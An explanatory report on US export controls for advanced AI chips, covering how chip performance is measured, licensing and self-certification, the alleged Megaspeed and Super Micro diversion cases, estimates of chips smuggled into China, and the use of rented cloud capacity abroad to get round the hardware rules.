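# Auditing compliance with AI chip export controls, and the use of cloud access to get round them

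## What do the chip export rules require companies to report about themselves?

Export controls are laws that restrict what companies may send abroad, and to whom. Since October 2022, the United States has applied them to advanced AI chips, the processors used to train and run large AI models. "Advanced" here means powerful enough to need a US licence for some destinations or users. The controls also cover any server that contains such a chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces most of these controls. They are part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules on exporting goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses.

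BIS gets most of its information about chips from documents that designers, exporters, cloud companies and their customers write about themselves. Auditing compliance means checking those documents against evidence from other sources.

The controls are mainly military in purpose. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Releases Clarifications of Export Control Rules* (2024) lists advanced weapons, faster military decision-making, electronic warfare, signals intelligence and the surveillance of citizens among the uses in China that concern the agency. The same chips also have many harmless uses. The GAO (the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress) lists both medical diagnosis and the modelling of nuclear explosions as applications of advanced semiconductors. Inspecting a chip does not show how it will be used, so the rules depend heavily on facts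 about the buyer and the buyer's plans.

### From designer to user

Several companies handle a chip before it is used. A designer such as Nvidia draws up the circuits. A foundry, called a "front-end fabricator" in the EAR, makes them on silicon wafers. The foundry or a separate packaging company then joins the finished piece of silicon, called a die, to its memory. Packaging can change the final product considerably. According to the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, Nvidia's H100 and H200 contain the same logic die, but the H100 has five stacks of memory and the H200 has six of a more advanced type.

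Server makers commonly put four or eight packaged chips in each server. Distributors may buy and resell the servers before they reach a data centre. The data centre's operator can use the servers itself or rent them out over a network, which is known as remote access. A renter may be in another country.

The Bureau of Industry and Security publishes definitions of some of these parties under the EAR. The exporter is the person in the United States with the authority to decide on and control the shipment. An intermediate consignee, often a bank or freight forwarder, acts as an agent in getting the goods delivered to the ultimate consignee, who receives them. US jurisdiction continues after the first delivery, because the EAR also cover "reexports" from one foreign country to another and transfers within a foreign country. Under the foreign direct product rule, they also cover many chips that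 foreign foundries make with US technology.

### Measuring a chip's power

The main yardstick is total processing performance (TPP). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a correction to the chip entry in the control list, gives the formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each one multiplies two numbers and adds a third, which the industry counts as two operations, so the formula includes a factor of 2. The bit length is the size, in bits, of the numbers being multiplied. If a chip has several processing units, their values are added, and if it works at several bit lengths, the highest result counts.

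Nvidia's datasheet for the H100 lists 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second. That figure assumes "sparsity", a shortcut in which the chip skips multiplications by zero. The EAR use the figure without the shortcut, which is half as large, at 1,979 trillion. Nvidia has already counted each multiply-accumulate as two operations, so the calculation is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. The 16-bit figures give the same answer, since the chip runs half as many operations on numbers twice as long. For the slower H100 that Nvidia sells on a standard plug-in card, the same calculation gives about 12,100.

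A chip falls into the top control category, 3A090.a, if its TPP is 4,800 or more, so either version is far above the line. A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 also qualifies if its performance density (TPP divided by the relevant area of silicon in square millimetres) is at least 5.92. The category excludes chips with a TPP below 4,800 that are not designed or marketed for data centres. The arithmetic is easy to repeat, but its main input is the highest speed the manufacturer advertises.

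### The rules since 2022

The controls have changed often, and not always in the direction of strictness.

- October 2022: The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) introduced the controls on advanced chips for China. Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor and Supercomputer-Related Export Controls and End-Use Controls*, a law firm's summary, shows that the original test depended partly on how fast a chip exchanged data with other chips, with a threshold of 600 gigabytes per second.
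- October 2023: The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced that test with the present thresholds. The density measure was there to stop a workaround, according to the legal briefing *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment*: buyers could otherwise combine many small chips to match one restricted chip.
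- January 2025: The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, set out worldwide licensing for chips and new controls on the weights of some AI models (the numbers that a model learns in training). BIS never enforced it.
- January 2026: The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) opened the way to sales of the H200 and similar chips to China. BIS had until then presumed that it would refuse such applications, and it now considers them case by case.
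- November 2026: The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) extended licensing to data centres abroad that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, among others, and formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule.

In May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, but it did not repeal it. Exporters were to start complying with most of the rule on 15 May, according to *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, a summary by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Another law firm, Pillsbury, later warned that the rule remained legally in effect and that companies had to judge for themselves how much risk to take. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the resulting uncertainty over which parts still applied. For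 about eighteen months, an auditor could not have relied on the published text to know what BIS expected.

### When a company needs a licence

A licence is the government's permission for a particular transaction. Three kinds of fact can make one necessary.

The first is the destination. Chips in the top category need a licence for Macau and for countries under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5 in the EAR), including China. They also need one for two further groups of countries that raise national security or missile concerns. In November 2026 BIS added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk of diversion. Diversion means moving a chip, after a sale that looked lawful, to a place or user for which nobody held the necessary licence.

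An exporter may also need a licence because of who the end user is. BIS keeps an Entity List of organisations that it considers a security risk, and exporters need a licence to supply them. For advanced chips, a broader test also applies, based on where a company and its ultimate parent (the company at the top of the ownership chain) have their headquarters. A Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company is therefore treated like its parent, even if its staff, offices and servers are all in Singapore. The January 2026 policy is stricter for such a subsidiary than for a buyer in China. BIS still presumes that it will refuse exports to Chinese-headquartered companies outside China, but it can consider H200 applications for buyers inside China on their merits.

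Ownership currently matters less for the Entity List, because the Bureau of Industry and Security has suspended its 2025 rule extending the restrictions on listed organisations to their affiliates. The bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension to 10 January 2027.

Finally, military and weapons end uses can require a licence no matter who the customer is. The November 2026 rule also treats large-scale remote access by Chinese-headquartered companies as a controlled end use.

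End-use controls usually apply only if the exporter has "knowledge" of the use. The EAR defines knowledge to include "an awareness of a high probability" that something is true, and BIS can infer that awareness when a person consciously disregards facts or deliberately avoids learning them. According to NYU's Compliance & Enforcement blog, this wording targets wilful blindness and has been in the EAR since 1996. An exporter who asks sensible questions and gets convincing lies in return may still lack knowledge, so a good forgery can put a sale outside an end-use control even when the seller is honest.

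### What companies state, and who checks it

Much of the system rests on self-certification, which is a company's own signed statement about a chip's destination, user or use, accepted without independent proof. The main documents are these:

| Statement | Who makes it | Usual check |
|---|---|---|
| Classification of the chip | Designer or exporter; sometimes the foundry or packaging company | Comparison with published specifications |
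| End-user statement | Foreign buyer or user | The seller's own enquiries; sometimes a visit by US officials |
| Licence application | Exporter or other applicant | Review by government departments and screening against watch lists |
| Export filing and shipping papers | Exporter, forwarding agent or carrier | Customs officers can compare them with the cargo |
| Notifications and reports to BIS | Exporter, foundry or other party named in the rule | BIS review of the report |
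| Voluntary self-disclosure | The company that suspects its own violation | BIS follow-up before it decides on a penalty |

Classification comes first, because a chip below the thresholds may need no licence at all. Foundries pose a particular problem here, since a customer could order a powerful chip while describing it as a weak one. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), the agency responded by reversing the burden of proof. Foundries and packaging companies must presume that a chip made with sufficiently advanced technology belongs in the top category. A designer's datasheet can overcome the presumption only if the designer is one that BIS has approved or authorised. Otherwise the foundry, or a packaging company that BIS has approved, must attest that the finished chip has fewer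 than 30 billion transistors, with somewhat higher limits in later years for chips without high-bandwidth memory. An end user's word is not enough. (The November 2026 rule narrows these options for designers in certain countries.)

The foundry's statement about a chip's transistor count is arguably one of the better-designed statements in the system, though the company is still reporting on itself. The foundry can estimate the count by multiplying the area of the die by the number of transistors its process fits into a square millimetre. It can therefore check what it is signing, which is rarely possible with statements about a customer's plans.

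End-user statements are much weaker evidence, because a signature creates legal responsibility but provides no new information about the goods. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 748*, which sets out special requirements for licence applications, contains several examples. Exporters of high-performance computers to some countries must attach a security plan signed by the end user. For items with a nuclear connection, the end user must promise in writing not to put them to forbidden uses. A model certificate for government buyers of certain other equipment has the signatory declare the contents "true and correct to the best of our knowledge".

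For AI chips, the same supplement requires the applicant to submit a purchase order or equivalent contract and to add up the TPP of all the chips in the order. An eight-H100 server has a total TPP of roughly 127,000. BIS will generally license no more than the quantity on the purchase order.

Companies must report the most when they apply to sell H200-class chips to China. The applicant must report how many of the chips it has shipped to US customers, and the computing power going to China and Macau may not exceed half of the amount shipped for use in the United States. The applicant must also confirm that the chips are not for military use, describe the physical security at the receiving site, and pass on the recipient's account of how it checks who its own customers are (know-your-customer, or KYC, checks). Finally, it must list intended remote users from China and seven other places, using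 information from the recipient or another party to the deal.

An independent US laboratory must then test a sample from every shipment to confirm the chips' processing power, memory and connection speeds. The laboratory chooses the sample itself and must have no financial stake in the sale beyond its fee. No independent party has to confirm the list of remote users. BIS says it will routinely check relevant parts of the certifications "using any methods it deems appropriate", so it can decide how thorough those checks are.

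Licence applications get a substantive review, though mostly on paper. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2025), BIS screens them against its watch lists, and the Departments of Defense, Energy and State can each make an independent recommendation. Officials may also carry out an end-use check, a visit before or after shipment to confirm that the location and holder of the goods match the paperwork. But GAO found that BIS did not give the other departments ready access to all the relevant information, which was spread across several computer systems. The part of BIS that handles licensing had 217 funded positions in fiscal 2013 and 218 in fiscal 2024. BIS processed nearly 38,000 applications of all kinds in fiscal 2023 and approved 85% of them, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* (2026).

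Companies also report to BIS outside the licensing process. Exporters must notify BIS before exporting some chips, and computers containing them, even when they don't need to apply for an ordinary licence. Foundries must report information about certain designers. US-headquartered companies can receive chips in the five newly added countries without a licence if the exporter meets reporting requirements.

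A company that discovers its own violation can also tell BIS voluntarily. The incentive is a lower penalty. Mondaq's *BIS's 2026 Enforcement Agenda Takes Shape* (2026) reports that Exyte, an engineering company, paid $1.5 million after a self-disclosure, when the legal maximum was over $5 million. MeriTalk, summarising GAO's work on the chip rules, lists self-reporting among the steps companies have taken to comply. These disclosures can reveal a lot about individual cases, but they are a poor guide to how common violations are, because a company must first notice the problem and then decide to report it.

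Lying in any of these documents is itself an offence. The misrepresentation provision in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Title 15* regulations covers false statements made to the agency directly or through another person, so it applies to a buyer who lies to an exporter that then files the application. The definition of an export control document includes supporting papers, electronic export filings and bills of lading.

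### Four claims an audit would test

A laboratory can settle what a chip is. The harder questions concern what happens to it afterwards, and company statements tend to run four different claims together:

1. Location: where the chip physically is.
2. Ownership: which company owns the chip, and which company is that owner's ultimate parent.
3. User: who runs computations on the chip, including anyone who rents it remotely.
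4. Use: what those computations are for.

Suppose a Malaysian company declares 1,000 H100s in a data centre near Kuala Lumpur. An inspector could visit, count the chips and compare their serial numbers with the invoices. If everything matched, that would be good evidence that the chips were there that day. To establish who owned them, the inspector would need purchase contracts and company registers, which can be misleading if a shareholder holds the company on someone else's behalf. Neither kind of evidence would show who was using the chips. The Malaysian company might be renting all of them to a customer whose ultimate parent is in Beijing, and the inspector would need customer contracts, payment records and account data to find that out.

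Even a correct customer name does not indicate what the customer uses the chips for. Under the November 2026 rule, whether a licence is needed can depend on that use, because BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. A Chinese company could rent the same chips in the same building for a recommender system or to train a general-purpose AI model, and only the general-purpose model would count towards the new licence requirement.

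## How have chips reached China despite companies' assurances?

US investigators have checked companies' assurances most closely in two connected cases. One involves Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. The other involves Super Micro, a Californian manufacturer that builds servers with Nvidia chips. In both cases, prosecutors allege that servers went to China although the paperwork listed buyers elsewhere. They have not charged either company or accused Nvidia. One defendant has pleaded guilty, and no court has yet ruled on the other allegations.

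### Megaspeed, 2024 to 2026

The main events were as follows:

- 2024: The Commerce Department opened an inquiry into Megaspeed after identifying suspicious activity. The date comes from a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice Departments, covered in Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026).
- Late 2024: US authorities sought records related to Megaspeed. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, told lawmakers about this request two years later, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Counsel Details 2024 U.S. Records Request on Megaspeed* (2026).
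- February 2025: Singapore's police and customs began investigating Megaspeed and several other companies over suspected false declarations in server purchases. The servers had gone through Singapore to Malaysia, and the police wanted to know whether they had then gone somewhere else. In the same month, Super Micro stopped doing business with Megaspeed.
- May 2025: BIS asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed.
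- June 2025: Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. Officials also checked Megaspeed in person in Singapore, together with local law enforcement, according to CNA's *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026).
- November 2026: The two US departments confirmed that the Justice Department was leading a criminal investigation.
- 8 December 2026: Prosecutors announced an indictment that connects Megaspeed with the diversion of servers to China.

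*DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (Oreskovic, 2026) describes the indictment as apparently the first official link between Megaspeed and chip smuggling. The new defendant is Shuwei Shao, a Chinese businessman who is a fugitive. *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (Department of Justice, 2026) alleges that Shao coordinated shipments to China and used his own companies as a front to conceal that the orders were for Megaspeed and for customers in China, some of them with ties to the Chinese military. Megaspeed says its business is lawful and that it has procedures for complying with US export controls, according to *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S’pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (The Straits Times, 2026).

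If prosecutors are right, a seller who checked those orders for Megaspeed's name might have found nothing wrong. Research into Shao might have revealed more. One of Shao's companies develops components for Chinese missile and radar systems, according to the Justice Department's account in Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026), an article produced with AI tools from official and press sources.

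In February 2026, Singapore's police concluded that they had too little evidence that Megaspeed's then chief executive had committed an offence. But they assessed that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role in the company, Evertiq reports. Export licensing depends partly on who controls a company, so that assessment raises a serious problem for anyone relying on Megaspeed's description of itself. A chip seller using a questionnaire is unlikely to get more accurate answers than police with powers of investigation did.

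### "Is informed" letters and what Nvidia knew

Nvidia's defence is largely about what it knew. A spokesperson pointed out in November 2026 that Megaspeed was neither on the Entity List nor the subject of an "is informed" letter when Nvidia blocked it. BIS uses these letters to formally tell a company that it needs a licence to ship to a specific customer (Gioino, 2026, *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*). On this account, Nvidia did more than the law required, and the spokesperson called the block "voluntary".

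Without a letter from BIS, a seller's obligations can depend on whether it had "knowledge" that a customer would divert the chips, which is easy to dispute afterwards. Once BIS has sent one, the seller needs a licence whatever it believes about the customer.

However, not having received a letter is only a partial defence, because the knowledge test also covers wilful blindness. When federal investigators ask a company about all its direct and indirect sales to one customer, the company has good reason to look harder at that customer. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed a month after the May 2025 request, which seems reasonably prompt. But if the late 2024 request also went to Nvidia, the company took roughly six months to stop selling after the first sign of official interest. How bad the delay looks depends on what the investigators asked and how much Nvidia sold to Megaspeed in the meantime.

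Super Micro blocked Megaspeed about four months before Nvidia did, so at least one compliance department in the supply chain had enough information to act by February 2025.

### Huang's testimony

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had long denied that there was a problem. On 17 May 2025, the month of the BIS request, Droulers (2025) reported that Huang saw no evidence of AI chips being diverted into China.

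Huang spoke to Congress twice in December 2026. The first occasion was a closed interview on 1 December, under oath, with two House committees. Three days later the committees' chairmen published the full record, as announced in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026). Huang's prepared statement included three claims about exports:

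- Nvidia had complied with all applicable export control laws.
- Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer that it believed was diverting them to China, or would do so.
- Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China, "to the best of my knowledge".

According to Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, Huang had accepted by the end of the interview that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China. Meeks said this contradicted Huang's earlier denials.

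Huang's concession was narrower than some headlines suggested, because it was about Nvidia chips in general, and he continued to say that Nvidia had found no evidence against Megaspeed. In the Senate on 3 December, he said that diversion was hard for Nvidia to control because it probably happened at the level of a "customer's customer's customer". Chips could therefore have reached China without Nvidia ever knowingly selling to a smuggler. Scribner (2026), in *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme*, reports that the Justice Department has said it has no evidence that Huang broke the law.

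Still, the prepared statement is mostly about belief, and the EAR's knowledge test covers more than that. A statement made "to the best of my knowledge" is also only as reliable as the speaker's efforts to find out. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), published by the committee's Republican majority, lists things that Huang did not know or could not recall, including how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, whether Megaspeed had subsidiaries, what checks Nvidia had made on it, and why the sales had stopped.

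The list comes from politicians who were trying to make Huang look bad, and his staff may be able to look up a sales figure he has forgotten. The question about Megaspeed's subsidiaries is more worrying, because a seller needs to understand a customer's corporate structure to know whether a sale needs a licence.

Nvidia may have stopped selling to Megaspeed because of a failed inspection. According to a *Fortune* report of the Senate hearing, which Oreskovic links to, Huang said that Nvidia blacklisted Megaspeed because it would not open some boxes. An unopened box doesn't prove diversion, but a seller can reasonably refuse to ship more to a customer who won't show where earlier shipments went.

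Nvidia has since told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that its quarterly report will be late. The Straits Times reports that the company is examining possible export control violations and reviewing its disclosures after the hearings.

### Should Commerce have acted sooner?

Commerce had suspicions about Megaspeed in 2024, but Nvidia could legally keep selling to the company until Nvidia chose to stop in June 2025. Members of both parties have criticised this. Meeks asked why the administration had not told Nvidia about its national security concerns. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, ordered Commerce to preserve its records and asked for a list of every "is informed" letter since January 2025. According to Gioino, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blamed Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick for not blacklisting Megaspeed earlier. Senator Maria Cantwell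 has also challenged the department's handling of the case, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Justice Department Leads Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Chip Sales* (2026).

Reports differ on why the Commerce Department's inquiry into Megaspeed stalled. Stanciuc (2026), in *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in*, relays a *New York Times* report that the department stopped after Nvidia's lawyer intervened. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) attributes the pause to a request from the Justice Department. Both accounts could be true, and the second would be fairly ordinary, since agencies often step back when prosecutors take over.

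The Department of Justice (2026) and the Department of Commerce said they issued their joint statement partly to "address inaccurate information", but they did not specify which reports they considered inaccurate. They also noted that prosecutors have charged 17 people in six investigations into semiconductor smuggling under the Trump administration.

The best argument for waiting is that warning a seller might also have alerted Megaspeed. Investigators often want a suspect to keep trading so that they can see where the goods and money go. But any advanced AI chips shipped during the investigation may be impossible to recover. A confidential letter to Nvidia would have been less likely to alert Megaspeed than a public listing, though Megaspeed would presumably have noticed when deliveries stopped.

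It is also unclear how much a letter would have achieved. It would have bound Nvidia, but not server makers that had not received one. Adding Megaspeed to the Entity List would have bound every exporter under the EAR. Neither measure would have automatically applied to an order from one of Shao's companies, unless the seller knew or suspected that Megaspeed was behind it.

### The Super Micro servers

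Prosecutors brought the first charges in the Super Micro case in March 2026 and expanded them in the December indictment. The charges do not name the company, but Super Micro has acknowledged that the case concerns people associated with it. The original defendants were Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in the company's Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker.

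Prosecutors allege in *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York) that the group used a Southeast Asian business, "Company-1", to buy servers for customers in China. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers between 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone, and they describe the total diverted only as "massive quantities". Many press reports treat the full $2.5 billion as the amount that reached China, which is more than the prosecutors specifically allege.

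The sales had to get past several checks. This is what prosecutors allege about each of them:

| Check | What the checkers allegedly saw | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Super Micro's approval of orders, 2024–2025 | Documents presenting Company-1 as the end user | The sales went ahead |
| Super Micro's compliance holds | False leases suggesting that Company-1 had enough data-centre space | Liaw and Chang allegedly took steps to remove the holds |
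| Super Micro's audit, August 2025 | Non-working replicas of servers in a rented warehouse | The charging announcement does not give one |
| Commerce's end-use check, December 2025 | Some of the same replicas | Prosecutors describe "an attempt to pass" |

The details of the holds and leases come from *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the March indictment. According to the summary, prosecutors also allege that Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor.

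The clearest failure was in approving orders, since Super Micro accepted the end-user documents and shipped the servers. Prosecutors claim less about the later checks. They allege an attempt to pass inspection, which doesn't establish that Commerce officials were fooled. Surveillance cameras recorded two of the alleged participants preparing the replicas for the Commerce visit, and prosecutors published some of the images.

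Super Micro's compliance team seems to have noticed that something was wrong. As Company-1's purchases grew, the team stopped shipments and started audits. But if the allegations are true, two of the people who wanted the sales to continue were senior enough to interfere. When executives lie to their company's compliance staff, the company can make false statements to BIS without those staff knowing.

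The compliance team had good reason to ask about the alleged leases, because servers on this scale are hard to house. If an eight-chip H100 server costs $300,000 and one with Nvidia's newer B200 chips costs $500,000, $2.5 billion would buy roughly 8,300 H100 servers or 5,000 B200 servers. Nvidia's own versions draw up to about 10.2 and 14.3 kilowatts respectively, so either fleet would need roughly 70 to 85 megawatts at full load, before cooling. A site of that size needs a large grid connection. An auditor could have asked the landlord to confirm the lease and the electricity supplier to confirm the connection, without relying on papers from Company-1.

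Switching on a sample of servers would have been an even simpler test, since the alleged replicas did not work. Looking at boxes and labels can show that a warehouse contains the right number of objects, but not that the objects are servers.

#### The link to Megaspeed

The December indictment connects the two cases. Super Micro put Megaspeed on hold in February 2025, but prosecutors allege that Liaw kept arranging servers for Megaspeed and its customers in China. According to Inquisitr's account of the indictment, Sun explained to Liaw that Megaspeed was unable to get through Super Micro's compliance checks and so was not one of its customers. Liaw then allegedly asked Sun to order more than 1,000 servers through a Japanese company, and wrote that the real buyer was Megaspeed.

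A month before these allegations appeared, a Super Micro spokesperson said that Megaspeed "is not, and has never been, a Supermicro customer" (Duprey, 2026, *Super Micro Gets Swept Up in Spreading Nvidia Scandal*). That could be true even if Megaspeed was the real buyer of 1,000 servers, because Super Micro's records might still show no sale to Megaspeed. The statement covers only the name on the order, but export controls also depend on who ends up with the servers.

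Super Micro describes itself as a victim and blames "three rogue individuals" for getting round its compliance process. Its independent directors have opened an investigation with outside lawyers and accountants. The company says it has cooperated fully with the authorities, but Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs has complained of "limited cooperation". According to Duprey, the ministry first raised the matter with US authorities in July 2025.

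Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reports that Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 and is due to be sentenced in September 2027. The plea is good evidence that some kind of conspiracy existed, but it doesn't establish what Liaw knew or exactly what the auditors saw. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and faces trial in March 2027, while Chang remains a fugitive.

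### How many chips have reached China?

Court cases cover only the shipments that investigators have found. Estimates of the total are much less certain, and they measure different things.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The median comes from a range of probabilities, not a count of known shipments. The top of the range is more than ten times the bottom, which suggests how little direct evidence there is.

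SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, gives a much larger figure. It says its data show that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a short news summary. The summary gives no method, time period or margin of error, so the figure is hard to assess.

Converting SemiAnalysis's 1.5 gigawatts into a number of chips takes some guesswork. An H100 uses up to 700 watts, so if SemiAnalysis counted only the chips' own power, the figure would mean about 2.1 million H100s. If it counted whole servers, it would mean roughly 1.2 million H100s or 840,000 B200s. If it also included 30% for cooling and other overheads, the number of B200s would fall to about 650,000. All of these numbers are well above the CNAS median.

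The Super Micro case can be put in the same terms, using the server prices assumed earlier:

| Figure | What it covers | Period | Approximate number of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least $510 million | Servers that prosecutors allege went to China | Late April to mid-May 2025 | 8,000–14,000 |
| About $2.5 billion | All of Company-1's purchases from Super Micro | 2024–2025 | 40,000–67,000 |
| CNAS estimate | Chips smuggled into China | 2024 | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
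| SemiAnalysis: more than 1.5 gigawatts | Restricted Nvidia chips that reached China | Not stated | 650,000–2.1 million |

The CNAS and SemiAnalysis estimates probably differ partly because they cover different periods. CNAS estimated the flow in a single year. SemiAnalysis's figure, published in December 2026, may cover everything that has arrived since the controls began.

The definition of a "restricted" chip could matter too. After the October 2022 rule, Nvidia sold Chinese customers slower versions of its chips that complied with the limits, and the October 2023 rule then restricted those versions. A count of restricted chips in China might include the ones Nvidia had already delivered legally, but an estimate of smuggling should not.

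Prosecutors work from the documents and messages of particular suspects, so their figures are specific but miss any scheme they have not discovered. A research firm can try to estimate the total stock of chips from evidence such as sales figures or data centres under construction, but it then has to separate smuggled chips from lawful ones, and any error in that step could be large.

Even the number of chips is an imperfect measure, because newer chips are much more powerful. A B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, more than twice that of an H100. If smugglers switched from H100s to B200s, the number of chips reaching China could fall while the total computing power rose.

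The lowest estimates look hard to defend for 2025. If the prosecutors are right about the $510 million, one group sent roughly as many chips to China in a few weeks as the low end of the CNAS range for all of 2024. The 1,000 servers that Liaw allegedly wanted for Megaspeed would have contained another 8,000 chips, assuming eight in each. But it would be a mistake to count every suspicious purchase as smuggling. Press reports put Megaspeed's purchases of Nvidia chips at more than $4.8 billion over two years, and prosecutors have not said how much of that went to China.

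### Which statements failed, and who could have tested them?

In the Super Micro case, the alleged false statement was that Company-1 was the end user and had the servers in Southeast Asia. Super Micro was best placed to test this, because it controlled the shipments and its compliance team was already suspicious as the orders grew. A thorough check would have been most useful before the large shipments of spring 2025, when Super Micro could still have refused to deliver. The August audit took place about three months after the alleged $510 million diversion, and the Commerce check about seven months after it, so even a perfect inspection could only have discovered the loss.

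BIS could also have acted earlier by asking, before each new batch, for proof that earlier servers had been installed, such as photographs of them running and confirmation from the data centre's landlord. This would have delayed honest customers, but some delay seems reasonable when a little-known company is buying $2.5 billion worth of servers. The number of such checks BIS could carry out would depend on its staffing.

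In the Megaspeed case, the statement most in doubt is who the buyer was. Prosecutors allege that other companies placed orders on Megaspeed's behalf, so the server maker would have had to trace the payments to test that statement. It could have asked who was paying, checked company registers for Shao's other businesses, and asked where the servers would be installed. It had particular reason to do so after February 2025, when it knew that Megaspeed wanted servers and could not buy them directly.

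Nvidia had the sales records, and Commerce had grounds for suspicion from 2024, but as far as the public timeline shows, Commerce first asked Nvidia for a broad set of those records in May 2025. With those records, investigators could compare the number of chips sold to Megaspeed with the number in its data centres, and the visit in June 2025 was an opportunity to start counting the chips there.

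Megaspeed has hired a US law firm to make a full inventory of its chips. The result will be more convincing if the law firm chooses which servers to test, switches them on, and compares their serial numbers with Nvidia's records instead of Megaspeed's. Even then, the inventory will show only where the chips are, not who rents them.

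## How does renting chips abroad get round controls on hardware?

A Chinese company that cannot buy controlled chips can rent them in another country and use them over a network, without moving the servers to China. Until November 2026 this was usually legal. Smuggling can involve false documents, and in the Super Micro case prosecutors allege that a group used them to move servers to China. Renting is harder to audit in one respect, because all the paperwork can be accurate and an inspector can find every chip at its declared address while the Chinese company is using them.

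### How a rental works

Before the rules changed, a typical rental had five steps:

1. A company based outside China bought servers and installed them in a country such as Malaysia, for which exporters did not then need a licence.
2. A Chinese company signed a contract to use some or all of the chips for a fixed period.
3. The Chinese company sent its software and training data to the data centre.
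4. Its engineers logged in from China and trained a model on the rented chips.
5. They copied the finished model back to China.

The chips' owner had to be non-Chinese to avoid the licensing test based on headquarters. According to TechSpot, a Singapore-based data-centre executive called renting "an obvious choice" for Chinese customers who wanted the best hardware without breaking the export rules.

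Renters can carry their data abroad by hand, so they don't need a fast connection. Four Chinese engineers flew from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur with hard drives full of data and rented about 300 Nvidia servers at a Malaysian data centre, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report of June 2025 summarised by Asia Times. The newspaper found no apparent breach of any law.

Getting the model home is easier still. A trained model is essentially a file of weights, and a trillion of them stored at 8 bits each take up about a terabyte, which a connection of 10 gigabits per second can carry in under 15 minutes. The company can then run the model in China on chips from Huawei and other local suppliers. Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, have worked this way, according to the account of a *Financial Times* report in TechRound's *Why Are AI Companies Moving AI Training Locations?*

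### Why renting was legal

In reply to an enquiry about cloud computing, BIS (2009) treated renting out computing capacity as a service outside the EAR, which cover goods, software and technology. It reasoned that the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". The provider therefore did not have to ask about a customer's nationality.

The enquirer also asked who exports the results of a computation when a foreign customer retrieves them. BIS answered that the provider is not normally the exporter, because the customer gets the main benefit. But the foreign customer could not be the exporter either, because the EAR define an exporter as a person in the United States. On those facts, neither had an exporter's duty to screen what left the data centre.

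BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) applied the same reasoning to software. A foreign customer who runs a program on a US server, without downloading it, sends data in and gets processed data back. BIS concluded that this was not an export of software, but said it might involve an export of technology, meaning technical information.

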